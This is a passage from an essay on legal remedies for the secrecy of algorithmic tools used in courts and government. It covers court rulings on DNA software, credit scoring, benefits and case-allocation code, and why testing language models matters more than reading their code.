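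Cybergenetics had offered to let a defence expert inspect the code under supervision, provided the expert took notes only by hand and accepted a $1 million penalty for improper copying. The trial judge refused to order less restrictive terms. The appeal judges reversed him and held that an independent expert could examine the code before the court decided whether to admit the evidence. Under their ruling, a defendant must show a "particularized need" for the code. The court considers whether expert testimony supports the request, how specific the request is, and how a protective order could safeguard the vendor's property. Later that month, a federal judge in Pennsylvania found this reasoning persuasive and upheld a subpoena for the same program's code.

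The trial court's March 2021 order, *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets* (Superior Court of New Jersey), required the code to be kept on a secure computer in a room without internet access. The defence could search it and ask for limited printouts, and the vendor could watch to prevent copying. Although this was a murder prosecution, the order refers to "the patents asserted in this action", presumably because somebody adapted it from a form for patent cases. This lends some support to Wexler's point that courts already have the procedures they need.

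There is disagreement about how much such inspections find. A brief described by the Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) said that independent reviewers had found errors in the code or use of at least two rival programs, serious enough to change outcomes. STRmix (2021) responded that the *Pickett* briefs made some incorrect statements about its software. A breathalyser case that New Jersey's highest court decided in 2008 is a clearer example. The court ordered the manufacturer to disclose the machine's code, and reviewers found a programming error that could distort the result when the machine took a third breath sample. The court required a correction and let the state keep using the machine, so disclosure improved the evidence without making it unusable.

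A defendant may be unable to meet the "particularized need" test because he does not know enough to say what he needs. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, a defendant sought information about facial recognition software. The Supreme Court of New Jersey could not decide whether he should get the source code because the record contained too little information about the software's reliability, and he did not yet know whether he needed the code. The court left him free to ask again, which is sensible only if he can first get error rates and test results.

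### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

When a company claims that information is a trade secret, European law has a judge or regulator examine the information. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the check had worked, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy.

In February 2025 the CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the firm had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation can mislead when two facts overlap. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A country may not decide in advance that trade secrets always,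 or even normally, outweigh the customer's interest in an explanation.

The customer may still never see the secret herself. But if the Wisconsin court had followed this procedure, it would at least have learned how COMPAS used gender. The ruling interprets EU data protection law, so it does not directly help most defendants in criminal courts.

### Secrets that belong to the state

The investment argument is much weaker when a government owns the software. BOSCO is a Spanish program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was turning down eligible people and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts agreed. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code.

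BOSCO applies fixed rules, which can be read in its code. If a programmer has made those rules stricter than the regulation, families lose the discount under a rule that no legislature or minister adopted. Civio also had a right to the code as a member of the public, without having to be a party to a benefits case or promise to keep the code confidential, so anyone with a later dispute can use what it learns.

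In 2018, Poland's Ministry of Justice introduced software that allocates cases to judges, and it refused to tell a civil society group, the ePaństwo Foundation, how the software worked. The Supreme Administrative Court ruled in 2021 that the algorithm was public information. The ministry then published a description but withheld the source code, so outsiders could not confirm that the software worked as described. The minister of justice was also the country's chief prosecutor at the time, so the same person was in charge of both the prosecutions and the software that chose the judges.

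For software that assigns cases to judges, security is a better argument for secrecy than commercial value, since nobody should be able to predict which judge will get a case. But a random number that stays secret until the draw can prevent such predictions. The ministry could publish the code in advance and the number after the draw, so anyone could repeat the draw and check the result.

### What each remedy lets a litigant do

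| Remedy | What the litigant can do | What he still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective order | Have his own expert study the tool and challenge it in court | He may not see the material himself, and he has to find an expert |
| Inspection by a court's expert | Get an independent answer, perhaps without paying for it | Control over which questions the expert asks |
| Code held by a third party | Have an expert rerun the exact version used in his case | A right of access, unless a court or contract gives him one |
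| Contract terms | Get the agreed information from the court, with no fight against the vendor | Anything the court did not bargain for |
| Publicly built tool | Read and test it, and use what other people have found | All of this, if the state keeps the tool secret |
| Exclusion | Have his case decided without the tool | Evidence from the tool that might have helped him |

A protective order helps a well-funded litigant most, because his own expert can look for the fault that matters to him. But it is slow. The New York prisoners sued in 2018, and the court didn't clear Rudin to see the material until September 2021. Neither a defendant whose bail hearing is tomorrow nor a tenant disputing $900 can use such an order.

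Contract terms help these people much more. Before buying a risk tool, a court can require the vendor to disclose the formula, report error rates for each group of defendants and give up any right to claim secrecy in a case. Every defendant then gets the information without having to ask a judge. Moore and colleagues would make such terms compulsory, as part of their wider argument for excluding secret systems. A vendor may charge more or refuse to bid, but a court can do without a tool like COMPAS, since simple published rules predict reoffending about as well.

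By the time a prisoner appeals, the vendor may have replaced the version of the software that scored him. Having a third party hold the code solves this narrower problem. Tschider proposes a broader "deposit and disclosure" system, in which developers would register details of an AI system's training and design so that outsiders could review them and test the system.

Having the state develop software prevents secrecy only if the state is willing to publish the code. New York City's medical examiner's office wrote its own DNA program and resisted releasing the code. After a federal judge ordered disclosure in 2016, a defence expert found that the program discarded some data in a way its developers had not disclosed.

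### Why source code may not explain a large model

Much of this law is based on the assumption that an expert can learn how a program works by reading its code. That is reasonable for TrueAllele, because people wrote its instructions, and an expert who knows what a step should do can check whether the code does it. A large language model's behaviour comes from its training instead, so if it leaves out the letter about the tenant's roof, no line of its code will explain the omission.

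If a court ordered a language model's developer to put everything in a secure room, as in *Pickett*, the tenant's expert could read it all without learning why the model missed the letter. She would do better with an ordinary computer, the exact version of the model and permission to run it on a few hundred altered files. She could move the letter to the front, change its wording or repeat the same request, and see when the model missed it. The protective orders in *Pickett* and *Flores* are meant to prevent copying, and the one in *Flores* also forbids manipulation. Courts would need orders that allow such experiments for a language model.

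This is why Tschider thinks the focus on the algorithm is misplaced. She also says that the most effective AI algorithms keep learning, so any explanation soon goes out of date. That applies less to the language models used in courts, which generally stay the same until the vendor releases a new version. A court can ask the vendor to keep the old version.

### Is opacity usually a choice?

Cofone argues that vendors choose much of the opacity they blame on complexity. His main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one in 500 patients appealed when the tool led to a refusal, and about nine in ten of those appeals succeeded. The company could have disclosed both figures without revealing any code.

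He therefore wants disclosure in stages. The public would get outcomes and error rates, and auditors or courts would get more sensitive material under confidentiality rules. When a vendor refuses, the buyer should ask what harm that particular disclosure would do. Commercial secrecy may justify withholding a tool's source code, but not its error rate.

This seems right for COMPAS, because Northpointe knew its formula and chose not to share it. Cofone also wrote in 2021 that inherently opaque models were rare among the tools useful to judges. Since then, judges have begun using general-purpose language models to summarise evidence, and his argument applies less well to them.

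Suppose a court buys a chatbot that millions of businesses also use. The vendor chooses whether to reveal what data it trained the model on, what standing instructions it gives the model and when it changes versions, and the court can press it to disclose all of that. But the vendor can't say why the model left out the letter. It probably doesn't know how often the model misses important documents in tenancy cases either, because it has never tested that, so secrecy isn't why the court lacks the error rate. Someone has to measure it, and the court is better placed than the vendor to do so because it has the old case files.

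A single court also has little bargaining power over a company with so many other customers. It has more if it buys together with other courts, or if it runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Running the model itself would not make the model's reasoning easier to follow, but the court could keep the exact version used for each summary, test it without asking permission and let a litigant's expert do the same. If the court instead signs a contract that forbids outside testing, the contract, not the model's complexity, prevents the tenant's expert from running her experiments.
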